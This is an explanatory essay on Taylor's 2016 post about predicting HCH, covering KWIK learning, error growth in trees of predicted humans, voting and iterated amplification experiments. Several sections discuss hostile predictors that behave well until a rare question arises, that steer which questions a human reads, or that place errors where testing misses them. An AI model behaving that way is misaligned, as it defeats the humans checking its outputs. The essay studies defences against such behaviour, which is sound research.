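# Jessica Taylor's "Predicting HCH using expert advice" and learning to imitate HCH

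## What is HCH, and why would an AI need to predict it?

*Predicting HCH using expert advice* is a short theoretical post in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Jessica Taylor published it on 28 November 2016 on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website for mathematical work on alignment (GreaterWrong, 2016). Taylor asks how well an AI with limited knowledge and computing power could predict HCH, an idealised tree of people who consult copies of themselves. She finds that such an AI can predict one person's reply to one question almost as well as its best source of predictions. Combining these predictions does not predict HCH well, because they lose the correlations between a person's answers to different questions. It does produce a similar system, built from imperfect imitations of the person, which Taylor thinks is useful in its own right.

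Taylor was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2015), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI. She thanks Ryan Carey, Paul Christiano and people at a workshop that November for help with the ideas. The whole post draws on Christiano's work, since he invented HCH.

### A person who consults copies of himself

Christiano, an alignment researcher, defined HCH in a post of 29 January 2016, *Humans Consulting HCH*. In his definition, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. When Hugh uses it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on without end. The acronym stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so it contains itself, as the process does.

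*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review of Christiano's ideas by the research organisation Ought, gives the example of a person who has fifteen minutes to answer "What is 351 × 5019?" Suppose Hugh gets this question and asks the machine for 300 × 5019 and 51 × 5019, intending to add the replies. A separate copy of Hugh takes each question and sees nothing else. The copy with 300 × 5019 asks the machine for 3 × 5019, receives 15,057 from a copy one level further down, and appends two zeros. The copy with 51 × 5019 asks for 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, receives 250,950 and 5,019, and returns 255,969. Hugh then adds 1,505,700 and 255,969 and answers 1,761,669.

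The scheme is attractive because no copy has to do anything hard. A person answering alone can solve only what fits into fifteen minutes. If they can delegate parts of the task, they are limited instead by the number of copies, and Ought describes HCH as the limiting case in which that number is unbounded. HCH also assumes that the machine replies instantly. If replies took time, the whole tree would have to finish within the top person's fifteen minutes, and delegating would gain nothing.

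Christiano had in mind questions on which a person's first answer is a poor guide to what the same person would conclude after long thought and good advice, such as how to spend a large sum for the greatest social benefit. HCH has an exact definition that depends only on how Hugh answers questions when he has the machine. If the better answer were instead defined as "what Hugh would think after ten thousand years of reflection", it would not be at all clear what that meant, or what state Hugh would be in by the end. Christiano therefore proposed HCH as the best precise model he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he called it "a pretty problematic model" and kept it for lack of a better one.

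### Predicting HCH, and building something like it

Nobody can build HCH, because nobody has a perfect imitation of a person. Christiano therefore defined versions that replace the perfect imitation with a real component. For a prediction algorithm P, he defines HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. He warns that this is totally different from P's prediction of HCH, and the two are easy to confuse.

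In the multiplication example, HCHᴾ has the algorithm P predict what Hugh would write after seeing the answers to his two sub-questions. Those answers are also P's predictions of what Hugh would say, so any errors in them become part of the information the predicted Hugh uses. To predict HCH, P instead has to predict the output of something separate from itself, the ideal tree with a true copy of Hugh at every point. P can use any method to do this. If it has worked out that the tree multiplies correctly, it can answer 1,761,669 without considering any sub-questions.

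Christiano expects HCHᴾ to make worse predictions than a system that predicts HCH directly, but to be easier to implement. Developers can correct P by recording how a real person answers with the current machine's help, but they can never look up what HCH would have said. Christiano makes this argument about a related construction, max-HCHᴬ, in which a learning algorithm A tries to maximise the rating of a person who can consult max-HCHᴬ. He thinks A would be much more likely to produce good actions if it maximised the rating that HCH itself would give, but conventional training can't be used for this because no one can supply that rating.

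HCHᴾ by definition cannot be more capable than P, and Christiano doubted that it would match P. He was also unsure whether it would follow the person's judgment. If Hugh is cautious, declining strange requests and distrusting surprising replies, the system becomes safer but less capable. Christiano considered it an open question whether a cautious person could achieve both safety and capability.

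Iterated amplification is Christiano's procedure for training a system of this kind. It begins with a person H and a weak model A₀. The person answers questions with the help of many copies of A₀, which makes a slow system that is more capable than either alone (the amplification step). Developers then train a faster model, A₁, to imitate that system (the distillation step). The cycle repeats with copies of A₁ to produce A₂, and so on, so that Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ)). If every imitation were perfect, each round would add one level to the tree and HCH would be the limit. In a passage quoted in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano describes the aim as building weak agents that do no problematic optimisation internally, then repeatedly combining them into more capable agents that still do none. The critic who quotes him does not see how a large number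 of dim agents could add up to a powerful understanding, unless they were in effect running the code of a general AI that none of them understood.

### Why small errors of prediction matter

The tree for 351 × 5019 is small enough that a few people could almost replace the AI, but most trees are much larger. Christiano's *An open theoretical question relevant to AI control* uses the example of counting the prime numbers with 100 binary digits. A person might ask the machine how many of them start with 10 and how many with 11. The copy answering each question might then split it by the next digit, and so on down to single numbers. The full tree ends in 2⁹⁹ of these, roughly 6 × 10²⁹. An AI has to predict nearly every answer in such a tree, and people will only ever check a tiny fraction of them.

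Some of the predictions will be wrong, however good the algorithm. Christiano starts from this point in *Active learning for opaque predictors*, which GreaterWrong dates to 3 January 2016, a few weeks before the post that named HCH. A sequence of observations does not, in general, determine the next one. Many rules would fit a thousand recorded answers from Hugh but give different answers to the next question, and the developers cannot tell from the data which rule is Hugh's.

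This would be tolerable if the errors were random, but they may not be. Christiano's example is a predictor that gives 50% probability to the ordinary account of where its observations come from and 50% to the hypothesis that someone is producing them in a simulation. Whoever controls the simulation may have aims of their own, and can make it match reality everywhere except in a very small number of strategically chosen situations that ordinary testing would almost certainly miss. Christiano acknowledges that the example is exotic, but the argument does not depend on simulations. He wants guarantees that hold in the worst case, which is a predictor that is wrong only where its errors do the most damage.

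Christiano distinguishes two ways in which errors could cause serious trouble. A system might keep making bad predictions about hypothetical situations that hardly ever arise in reality, so that nobody corrects them, or a few bad predictions might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He thinks the uncorrected errors are the more fundamental difficulty. This seems right for HCH, since almost every question in the tree is hypothetical in his sense. *Reliable prediction*, a short overview of the same problem, starts from the danger of a single mistake. Most guarantees in statistical learning theory are too weak for high-stakes use, where new questions may not resemble the training data and one error can be disastrous.

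In the simulation example, the predictor can discard the false hypothesis the first time a person gives a real answer in a situation where the two hypotheses disagree. The practical problem is to find such situations quickly. This is an active learning problem, in which the learner chooses which questions to ask the human.

Christiano's *An open theoretical question relevant to AI control* gives a numerical example. Each day the system answers 100,000 questions, and a person has time to answer only one of them. A day is good only if every prediction is acceptable. The write-up assumes that some acceptable predictor exists, and that the system's total log loss will never exceed that predictor's by more than 10 bits. (Log loss is a penalty that grows as the probability given to the true answer shrinks.) Suppose the person answers a random question each day. On a bad day, the system's expected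 loss across all 100,000 questions is at least one bit higher than the acceptable predictor's, but a random question accounts for only a hundred-thousandth of that excess on average. There can therefore be 10 × 100,000, or a million, bad days before the excess reaches 10 bits, which is about 2,700 years.

Christiano did not believe that any strategy could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days, and he would have been very happy to reach that figure. Ten bits of permitted loss leave room for 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally probable models, and if each errs on a different question, each human answer can expose only one of them. Standard methods do reach the figure if the predictor keeps an explicit list of hypotheses and enough of them are good, because the person can then answer whichever question divides the hypotheses most. "Opaque" in the title of the January post refers to the case where no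 such list is available. Asking the predictor which questions it expects to answer badly does not help much, because the person needs to know how far it falls short of an acceptable predictor, and nobody can separate that shortfall from the difficulty of the question by looking from outside.

A tree makes this harder. Suppose the system gives an absurdly large number when asked how many 100-digit binary primes begin with 100100. If it can predict that it will give this number, then when it predicts the answer for 10010, it will predict a person who receives the absurd number and adds it in. The error can spread this way to the top of the tree. Christiano thought that if the tree version of the problem proved impossible to solve, this would be a real challenge to the whole plan of building capable systems out of predicted human answers.

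### Asking the human only when predictors disagree

Taylor's first reply was *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, which GreaterWrong dates to 17 February 2016. She simplifies the problem to a pool of n predictors. One is good, but nobody knows which, and the others may be arbitrarily hostile. The system has to imitate a human almost as well as the good predictor does.

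Taylor objects that Christiano's approach could let a hostile predictor choose which questions the human sees. If the system searches for points of disagreement and puts them to the human, the hostile predictor need only disagree with the good predictor about some weird question to get it asked. The results will be bad if the question is one that no person should read. *Reliable prediction* reports a milder form of this problem in ordinary active learning, where searching for the most ambiguous question tends to turn up strange ones that teach the learner little.

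Taylor's refinement drops the search. The system receives questions one at a time from whatever it is being used for, and it must answer each before it sees the next. If the predictors that have scored well so far roughly agree, the system gives their common prediction. If they disagree significantly, it asks the human, passes on the human's answer, and scores every predictor against it. Taylor hoped to prove that the human would not have to answer many more questions than there are predictors, give or take a constant factor.

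Under this rule, no single predictor can show the human an arbitrary question. A hostile predictor can still behave well until a suitable question arises naturally, but Taylor thinks such questions are unlikely to be harmful if the rest of the system is set up correctly. That condition is important for HCH because the questions come from predicted people further up the tree, so how natural they are depends on those predictions.

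Another practical problem is that the predictors may disagree when the system has no time to wait for a person. Taylor suggests searching ahead for likely questions on which the predictors disagree, and settling them before they come up. This brings back some of the searching she had objected to, so she keeps the search weak, meaning that it must not examine the predictors' internal workings or go through a vast number of possibilities. The questions a weak search finds will carry little information about the predictors' internals, so a hostile predictor would have had little chance to plant them.

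In February this was a proposal without a proof. Taylor admitted that she had started on the problem before searching the literature enough, and that her setting closely resembled KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which learning theorists already knew about. In KWIK learning, a learner must either predict accurately or report that it cannot. Taylor took the guarantee for the November post from KWIK learning.

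## How well can one person's answers be predicted from experts that may be wrong or hostile?

Learning theorists have long studied how to use predictors of unknown quality, a problem called prediction with expert advice. An expert here is a program that gives probabilities for the next answer. The learner makes a prediction every time and aims for a total loss not much above that of the best expert in hindsight. A simple method is to average the experts' probabilities, giving more weight to experts that have predicted well. If K experts start with equal weight, the average gives the whole sequence of answers at least 1/K of the probability that the best expert gives it, so the learner's total log loss is at most log₂ K bits higher than the best expert's. With 1,024 experts, the difference is at most 10 bits, regardless of how many answers there are or how hostile the other experts are.

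This bound limits the total loss to 10 bits but allows any distribution of that loss across questions. The learner can lose a hundredth of a bit on each of a thousand questions, or all 10 bits on one question by giving the true answer a probability 1,024 times smaller than the best expert did. If that question was whether a person would approve some irreversible action, accurate predictions on the other questions do not help. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues therefore look for guarantees that a system will make no significant mistakes after a certain period. They reject a method that offers a set of possible answers containing the true one about 95% of the time, because even one error could be highly undesirable.

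### A learner that may decline to answer

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced KWIK learning. In this setting, an adversary picks the true rule from a known set of hypotheses and then poses questions in any order. For each question, the learner either predicts the answer or outputs ⊥, meaning "I don't know", and it observes an answer only after outputting ⊥. A run fails if any prediction is off by more than ε, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of ⊥s must also stay below a limit that does not depend on the number of questions.

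In their noise-free example, one regular at a bar starts fights and another prevents them whenever he is present. The owner wants to predict whether there will be a fight from who is in the bar. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The learner makes a prediction when all the remaining pairs imply the same outcome. Otherwise it outputs ⊥ and watches what happens. Each such observation rules out at least one pair, so the learner needs at most 89 observations, even though 1,024 different groups of regulars could turn up.

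The freedom to pose questions in any order matters for HCH. Many guarantees in learning theory assume that later questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. In a tree of predicted people, each prediction affects what the people above and below it ask next, so the learner's output changes the distribution. Li and colleagues had in mind a similar problem, in which an agent's actions determine what it observes.

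*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, uses a simple case to show that forbidding mistakes can force a learner to output ⊥ very often. Suppose exactly one string of n binary digits gets the answer "yes". A learner that may make one mistake can answer "no" until it is wrong, and from then on it knows the rule. A KWIK learner, which may make no mistakes, may have to output ⊥ 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is more than a million for n = 20. For any finite set of N hypotheses, allowing one mistake lowers the guaranteed limit on ⊥ outputs from N − 1 to about √(2N), or from about a million to about 1,400 when N is a million. That trade is attractive in most applications, but Taylor could not accept it because the one permitted mistake might be catastrophic.

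### Taylor's guarantee for a single human

Taylor models the true human as a function H that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. Each of the K experts, P₁ to P_K, is a probability distribution over possible humans. As the true human's answers come in, an expert shifts its probability towards the possible humans who would have given them. On round i the learner receives a question Xᵢ and outputs either a distribution over answers, Qᵢ, or ⊥. If it outputs ⊥, it then sees Yᵢ, an answer sampled from H(Xᵢ).

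Taylor assumes that one expert, P_k, is correct, in the sense that H really is a random draw from P_k. The learner does not know which expert this is, and the others may be arbitrarily bad. With high probability, every distribution that the learner outputs then satisfies

‖Qᵢ − P_k(Yᵢ | the data so far)‖₁ < ε

and it outputs ⊥ at most Õ(K/ε²) times, where the Õ hides constants and logarithms. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. This is twice the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event.

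The guarantee compares Qᵢ with the correct expert's prediction, not with Hugh's actual answer. Suppose Hugh is asked which of two charities to support. 70% of the Hughs whom the correct expert still considers possible would choose the first, but the real Hugh would always choose the second. A learner that gives the first charity 70% still meets the standard perfectly. Taylor chose this standard because she wanted to know how good a prediction to expect from an AI with given capabilities. If no expert knows which charity Hugh prefers, the learner can find out only by asking him, and it asks only when the experts disagree.

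Taylor called the assumption that there is a correct expert "pretty sketchy". She expected the basic picture to hold without it, but later lost that confidence.

### Where the number of questions comes from

Taylor does not prove the guarantee in her post. The main idea can be seen in the case of two experts and yes/no questions, which Li and colleagues work through for their noisy union algorithm. Each expert gives a probability of "yes". The human answers "yes" with some true probability, but the learner sees only the answer. The adversary may never pose the same question twice, so the learner compares the experts' records across different questions rather than estimating the probability from repeated answers.

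Suppose that one of two experts is always within ε₀ = ε/4 of the true probability. If the experts' predictions differ by at most ε, the learner predicts their midpoint. The midpoint is at most 2ε₀ from the good expert's prediction, which is at most ε₀ from the truth, so the error is at most 3ε₀. The learner doesn't need to know which expert is good.

If the experts differ by more than ε, the learner outputs ⊥ and sees the human's answer, which it records as 1 for yes and 0 for no. It then adds the squared difference between that number and each expert's probability to that expert's total penalty. A single answer can favor the worse expert. Suppose the true probability is 0.6, the good expert gives 0.6 and the bad one gives 0.8. If the answer is yes, the bad expert's penalty is 0.04 and the good expert's is 0.16. If the answer is no, the penalties are 0.64 and 0.36. On average, the bad expert's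 penalty is 0.28 and the good expert's is 0.24. The difference, 0.04 per question, is the square of the distance between their probabilities. If the good expert is only within ε₀ of the truth, its average advantage is still at least half the square of that distance.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a sum of bounded random quantities ends up far from its expected value. Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the distances between the experts on the n questions where they disagreed by more than ε. The probability that the good expert nevertheless has the higher penalty after those n questions is at most

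exp(−(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)/8) ≤ exp(−2ε₀²n),

where the second step holds because every distance exceeds 4ε₀. Li and colleagues set the right-hand side equal to δ/3 and solve for n:

n = ln(3/δ) / (2ε₀²).

After n disagreements, the learner can drop the expert with the larger penalty. The experts may themselves be learning algorithms, and the other two thirds of δ cover the chance that they fail.

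If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, then ε₀ is 0.025, ln(3/δ) is about 4.09, and n is about 3,275 questions. Halving ε to 0.05 quadruples n to about 13,100. Extra confidence requires far fewer additional questions than extra precision. Reducing δ a hundredfold, to 0.0005, raises n only to about 6,960.

Much of this number is a margin for an expert that is itself slightly wrong. If one expert's probabilities were exactly right, the learner could safely predict the midpoint whenever the two experts differed by up to 2ε. The same argument would then give n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²), or about 150 questions. Halving ε would still quadruple the number.

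### More experts, and answers in words

With K experts, Li and colleagues run the comparison on pairs. There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, but a more careful analysis brings the number of questions down to the order of

(K/ε²) ln(K/δ),

plus any ⊥s from experts that are still learning.

Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009), in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*, give an algorithm that reaches this bound. The learner predicts when all the remaining experts' predictions lie within ε of each other. Otherwise it asks the person, and uses the answer to compare every two experts whose predictions differ by at least ε/2. Once it has compared a pair m times, where m is of the order of (1/ε²) ln(K/δ), it drops the expert with the worse record. If the highest and lowest predictions are more than ε apart, the correct expert must be at least ε/2 from one of them. Every question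 therefore adds a comparison between the correct expert and at least one rival, and each of the K − 1 rivals can remain for at most m such comparisons.

The argument holds for any rivals, including hostile ones. A hostile expert that stays close to the others can hardly change the prediction, and one that disagrees uses up its limited number of comparisons. It can still waste the human's time before it is eliminated. Diuk and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, since an adversary can arrange the questions so that the learner has to eliminate the wrong experts one by one. Doubling the number of experts adds one bit to the loss bound in classical prediction with expert advice, but it more than doubles the worst-case number of questions in KWIK learning.

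This theorem does not quite cover Taylor's setting. It concerns yes/no answers, while her experts give distributions over text. Its simplest version also assumes fixed hypotheses, but her experts change their predictions as data arrive. Li and colleagues do allow experts that learn, but each must itself be a KWIK learner that can output ⊥ only a limited number of times, whereas Taylor's experts always give a prediction.

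Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, close much of this gap. They allow any finite or countable set of symbols, so a symbol could be a whole text, and each of their K hypotheses may base its next prediction on everything observed so far. The learner averages the hypotheses, weighted by how well each has predicted. A hypothesis counts as plausible until the probability it assigned to the observed data falls below δ times the probability the average assigned to that data. The learner outputs the average if every plausible hypothesis is close to it, and otherwise outputs ⊥. For an error of ε in total variation distance, the number of ⊥s is again of the order of (K/ε²) ln(K/δ).

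The setting of Lattimore and colleagues still differs from Taylor's in two ways. Their learner sees the true symbol on every round, while Taylor's sees the human's answer only after ⊥. Their symbols also form one sequence drawn from the correct hypothesis, with no adversary posing separate questions. The argument probably still works with both changes, since a learner that updates only after ⊥ keeps its weights unchanged on the other rounds, but Lattimore and colleagues do not prove this version.

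The restriction to a short list of experts is harder to remove. *Reliable prediction* notes that it is hard to prove KWIK guarantees for anything more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors. Even for linear functions of d variables with noisy observations, Li and colleagues report a bound on the number of answers needed that grows roughly as d³/ε⁴, where ε is the allowed error. If the rule is "yes if all of these conditions hold", with the conditions drawn from n possible ones, a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) answers, which is about a million for n = 40. Taylor and colleagues hoped researchers would extend KWIK to richer classes such as neural networks, and expected this to require different statistical assumptions.

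### Freezing the learner

So far, the learner changes whenever it receives an answer. Taylor needs a fixed function Ĥ to replace H in a larger computation, where thousands of calls may depend on one another. If the learner kept changing, two calls with the same question could go to different predictors, and there would be no single Ĥ to analyse. A call could also return ⊥ deep inside the tree, where no human is available to answer.

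She therefore adds a stage of active learning. After setting up the learner, the developers search for inputs on which it outputs ⊥, ask the human those questions, and continue until no such inputs remain. They then freeze the learner and use it as Ĥ. The search is necessary because KWIK learning limits how many times the learner outputs ⊥, but not when. A learner can answer a million questions in a row and then output ⊥ on the next one because its experts disagree.

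The bound ensures that the developers will eventually run out of such inputs, but they cannot tell from it when this has happened. A hostile expert may disagree with the others on only a few strange inputs, so to be sure that none are left, the developers need a search that can find them among all possible strings of text.

Taylor had warned against this kind of search in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, because it lets a hostile predictor choose what the human reads. The November procedure requires the search to be exhaustive, and Taylor does not explain how to reconcile this with her warning.

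*Reliable prediction* mentions the compromise of asking only questions sampled from a realistic model of the questions that people ask. For HCH, the developers could run the tree with the current learner and collect the questions that its predicted people produce. A hostile expert would then have less influence over what the human reads, since it could no longer get a question asked merely by disagreeing about it. But sampling misses rare disagreements. On a missed question, the frozen learner would still output ⊥, so Ĥ would have no answer unless someone stopped the computation to ask the human.

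## Why do accurate predictions of one person fail to predict HCH, and what do they give instead?

Suppose the search succeeds, and the developers freeze an Ĥ whose answer to every question is within ε of the correct expert's prediction. Taylor then replaces H with Ĥ in a larger computation g, which may call Ĥ many times and combine the answers. Using an example with just two questions, Taylor shows that g(Ĥ) can fail to predict g(H) even when each single prediction is as good as possible.

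In Taylor's example, the human answers 0 to question "a" and 1 to question "b", or the other way round. The AI considers the two cases equally likely, so its best prediction for either question is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It can also infer that the two answers add up to 1, since that is true in both cases. But when g adds Ĥ's answers to "a" and "b", it calls Ĥ twice, and each call samples an answer independently. The sum is 0 with probability 0.25, 1 with probability 0.5 and 2 with probability 0.25, so g(Ĥ) is wrong half the time.

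A smaller ε would not help, because neither single prediction contains any error. The learner's option to output ⊥ doesn't help either, because every expert may give 50% for both "a" and "b", which leaves no disagreement to trigger a question. If "a" were asked anyway and the answer were 0, the correct expert would predict 1 for "b", while an expert that had assumed the answers were independent would stay at 50%, and the learner would detect the disagreement.

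### Experts that know how the answers are related

Taylor's experts contain more information than this procedure uses. Each expert is a distribution over possible humans, so it implies a probability for every combination of answers, and the correct expert would predict a sum of 1. But another expert might give the same probabilities as the correct expert for each separate answer while treating all the answers as independent, so no answer to a single question can count against it.

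Asking both questions together would expose this expert, because it gives a 50% probability to the two answers being equal, which the correct expert rules out. If the answers differ, the evidence favours the correct expert by two to one, and ten unrelated pairs like this would favour it by 1,024 to one. Taylor accepts that longer experiments can catch such an expert, but objects that they require more resources and help little when g makes very many calls.

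The following example, which is not in her post, supports the objection. Suppose Hugh will answer n yes/no questions, and the correct expert knows only that the number of yeses will be even, with every such pattern equally likely. Any n − 1 of the answers then look exactly like independent coin tosses, because the remaining answer can always make the total even. A test on those n − 1 answers therefore can't distinguish the correct expert from one that assumes independence. Only the last answer can distinguish them, because the correct expert predicts it with certainty. If g checks whether the number of yeses is even, g(H) always returns "yes" and g(Ĥ) returns "yes" half the time. To discover that the independence assumption is wrong, the human has to answer every question that g would ask, which makes the predictions unnecessary.

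Real people's answers are probably related in simpler ways, many of which could be detected from pairs of answers. But a guarantee against hostile experts has to cover the relation that is hardest to detect. Taylor wrote that she had "basically given up" on using untrusted advice to predict large computations made of calls to H, because an expert can alter the correlations in too many ways that short experiments miss.

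### A tree of slightly different clones

Taylor thinks g(Ĥ) is useful even though it predicts g(H) badly. She describes it as a collaboration among clones of one person. The clones differ in whatever the AI doesn't know about the person, because each call to Ĥ samples those details anew from the AI's probabilities.

Her example is Bob's favourite colour. Suppose g asks for it twice and checks that the replies match. If the real Bob has a settled favourite, he passes every time. If the AI assigns 70% probability to blue and 30% to green, two clones of Bob disagree 42% of the time. Ought describes saving work by storing each answer and reusing it whenever the same question comes up. This would fix the colour example but not the example with "a" and "b", because those are different questions.

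Taylor found the variation among clones "pretty weird". She had not thought about it at length, but saw no serious problem for most uses of HCH. People should be able to work with clones who differ from them slightly, and the differences will be slight if the AI knows the person well. This seems right for 351 × 5019, where a clone's tastes don't matter. It is less clear for how to spend a large sum, where one clone might draw up a budget for a charity that another has rejected elsewhere in the tree. The person at the top can prevent some of this by writing their assumptions into each sub-question, but has to know which ones the clones might not share. Christiano told Taylor that he was optimistic about g(Ĥ) and pessimistic about predictions of HCH that take correlations into account.

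We get HCH itself if g passes the question to H, sends each of H's sub-questions to a new call, and returns the replies. If Ĥ takes H's place, every answer in the tree is a prediction that builds on other predictions, so the result is HCHᴾ, with the frozen learner as P. Taylor gave up on getting P's prediction of HCH, and her two questions show how much that can differ from HCHᴾ. Asked directly for the sum of the answers to "a" and "b", P can reply 1. HCHᴾ adds the results of two separate calls and returns 1 only half the time, so it is less capable here than the predictor inside it. Christiano had suspected this would happen.

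### How errors grow with the number of calls

Apart from correlations, the small error in each prediction can also add up. We can isolate this effect by comparing g(Ĥ) with the same computation run call by call on the correct expert's predictions, so that both versions ignore correlations. If we switch from the correct expert to Ĥ one call at a time, each switch changes the distribution of the final result by at most ε in total variation distance. N switches therefore change it by at most Nε, regardless of how the calls use one another's outputs.

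Even a small tree needs very precise predictions. To keep the total drift of 1,000 calls within 1%, ε must be 0.00001. With δ at 0.05, the two-expert bound allows for about 330 billion human answers, which would take more than 10,000 years at one per second. The bound grows with the square of the number of calls, N, and is a 66-digit number for the tree that counts 100-digit binary primes. The bound that Lattimore and colleagues prove for K experts depends on ε in the same way. An exchange in 2021 returned to the number of human answers needed.

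Nε is a worst case, in which every error pushes the result in the same direction and nobody further up the tree notices. Taylor mentions that one can do better by sampling Ĥ's answer to the same question several times and taking a majority vote. She links to a post by Christiano, probably the one from October 2016 in which he named reliability amplification, the problem of turning a system that usually works into one that works much more reliably.

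If each sample is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five is wrong about 0.9% of the time. If each is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong with probability about 0.00001, the error rate that 1,000 calls require. Voting would take five times as much computation, but the two-expert bound would fall from 330 billion human answers to about 330,000.

This calculation assumes that there is a single right answer and that the sound samples agree on it. Christiano's post describes a case with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks one of the hundred at random. Unless the agents with good answers can recognise each other's answers as good, voting cannot push the error rate below 1%. He therefore proposed that three agents talk, each suggest an action, and then vote on which of the three suggestions they approve of. The agents must have roughly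 equal ability, since one far cleverer than the other two could talk them into a bad choice.

### When every sample makes the same mistake

A vote helps only against errors that are independent across samples. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that a copy of himself feels an irresistible urge to destroy the world on one day in a million. Even in a large group of copies, two will hardly ever feel the urge at once, so he thinks the group could reduce the risk to one day in a billion. He treats situations that cause a copy to fail as a separate problem. All the copies face the same situation, so they may all fail together.

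Suppose Ĥ's 10% error rate comes from always being wrong on a tenth of the questions. All five samples are wrong on those questions, so voting leaves the error rate at 10%. If Ĥ is wrong 60% of the time on some question, voting makes it less accurate, because a majority of five samples is wrong 68% of the time. Taylor's guarantee would limit such failures if it held, because it requires Ĥ to be close to the correct expert on every question. But Ĥ could still repeat the correct expert's mistakes, and ordinary neural network training does not ensure this closeness on every question.

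Language models share many of their mistakes across samples. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), on voting in a mathematics competition, gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated votes are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two votes. Eight votes with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.906 between two estimates of the same quantity by the same model, which makes 30 estimates worth about 1.1. The estimates did scatter independently around the model's average for each question, but the average itself was off. For HCHᴾ, this means that fresh samples of a clone can remove the scatter and leave the predictor's settled misconceptions in place.

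Adding more voters or varying their instructions does not solve this. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows, in a statistical model of voting, that shared errors keep a committee's error rate above zero however large the committee grows. *Model Capability Dominates* finds that giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy does not fix the problem. Different models share fewer errors, but in the estimation task their errors still had a high correlation of 0.591.

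Voting can work very well under better conditions. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes models that learn harder arithmetic from answers they generated themselves. When the researchers kept only answers on which at least four of five separately trained models agreed, accuracy on multiplying 5-digit by 6-digit numbers rose from 31% to 93.3%. They could leave the other questions out of the training set, but a person in the tree still needs a reply to such questions. Another system completed a task of more than a million steps without an error by splitting it into very small steps and voting on each. How well voting works in the tree therefore depends largely on whether its questions can be broken into pieces so simple that the predictor has no consistent misconceptions about them.

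### Which tree does iterated amplification approach?

Iterated amplification would lead to HCH if every imitation were perfect. Hubinger (2020) explains in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that this would require the model to predict perfectly on all possible inputs, which takes unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time.

With finite resources, training that converges produces HCHᴾ instead of HCH, because the model only predicts what the person would say with the model's help. Iterated amplification therefore aims for what Taylor considered feasible, and it doesn't need the correlations she could not obtain. Errors can still grow, and each round of imitation can add more because the trained model answers in a single step, without running the tree.

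Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tried the procedure on five algorithmic puzzles in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). In one of them, the model X receives a permutation of up to 64 elements and has to output where an element ends up after k applications, for k up to 63. To apply the permutation 2k times, the person asks X where the element goes after k applications, and then where the resulting element goes after k more. The other puzzles include finding the shortest path through a network and evaluating a variable defined in terms of other variables.

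A short hand-written program H took the human's place in these experiments. To call it less often, Christiano and colleagues trained a second network, H′, to imitate it, so H′ had the role that Ĥ has in Taylor's scheme. Four processes ran at once:

1. H split questions into sub-questions, X answered them, and the system recorded each exchange.
2. H′ learned from these records to predict H's next sub-question or final answer.
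3. H′ and X together answered a much larger number of questions.
4. X learned to give the resulting answers directly.

Taylor freezes Ĥ before using it, but H′ had to keep learning. As X improved, its replies changed, so H′ had to predict how H would react to replies it had not seen before. H′ also had no equivalent of ⊥.

X learned all five puzzles, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. Its training used about twice as much computation per question. It required 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H per puzzle, whereas ordinary training required tens of millions of correct answers. Learning how a person divides a problem can therefore take much less data than learning to solve it from examples.

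Errors did grow with depth. In the permutation puzzle, H′ and X together were slightly less accurate at each level than X alone was one level down, because one correct answer required several correct sub-answers. The loss stayed small over the few levels involved. In the shortest-path puzzle, H also checked X's replies. It got two candidates for the next point on the path, discarded any that was not adjacent to the current point, and compared distances if both were adjacent. A careful human could limit the spread of errors in the same way wherever an answer is easy to check. But a program has no unknown tastes or traits, and no predictor in the experiment was hostile, so the results provide little evidence about Taylor's problem with correlations.

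### A test with weaker and stronger predictors

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, ran the closest recent test and cite the 2018 work as a precedent. Their models also learn from answers assembled from their own sub-answers, with a supplied plan for dividing each problem. The researchers prove that the error rate of an assembled answer is at most the sum of the error rates of its parts, plus the rate at which correct parts are assembled into a wrong answer. Like Nε, the first term adds up error rates without assuming that errors are independent.

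In one experiment, a small network learned to find a route through a single room, then trained for twelve rounds on routes through up to 13 connected rooms. A network that started at 99.4% accuracy on one room ended with an average of 80.9% on 2 to 13 rooms, and one that started at 79.9% ended at 19.4%. If each room failed independently at the starting rate, the averages would have been about 96% and 25%. Both networks did worse, which suggests that repeated imitation added errors beyond the original predictor's.

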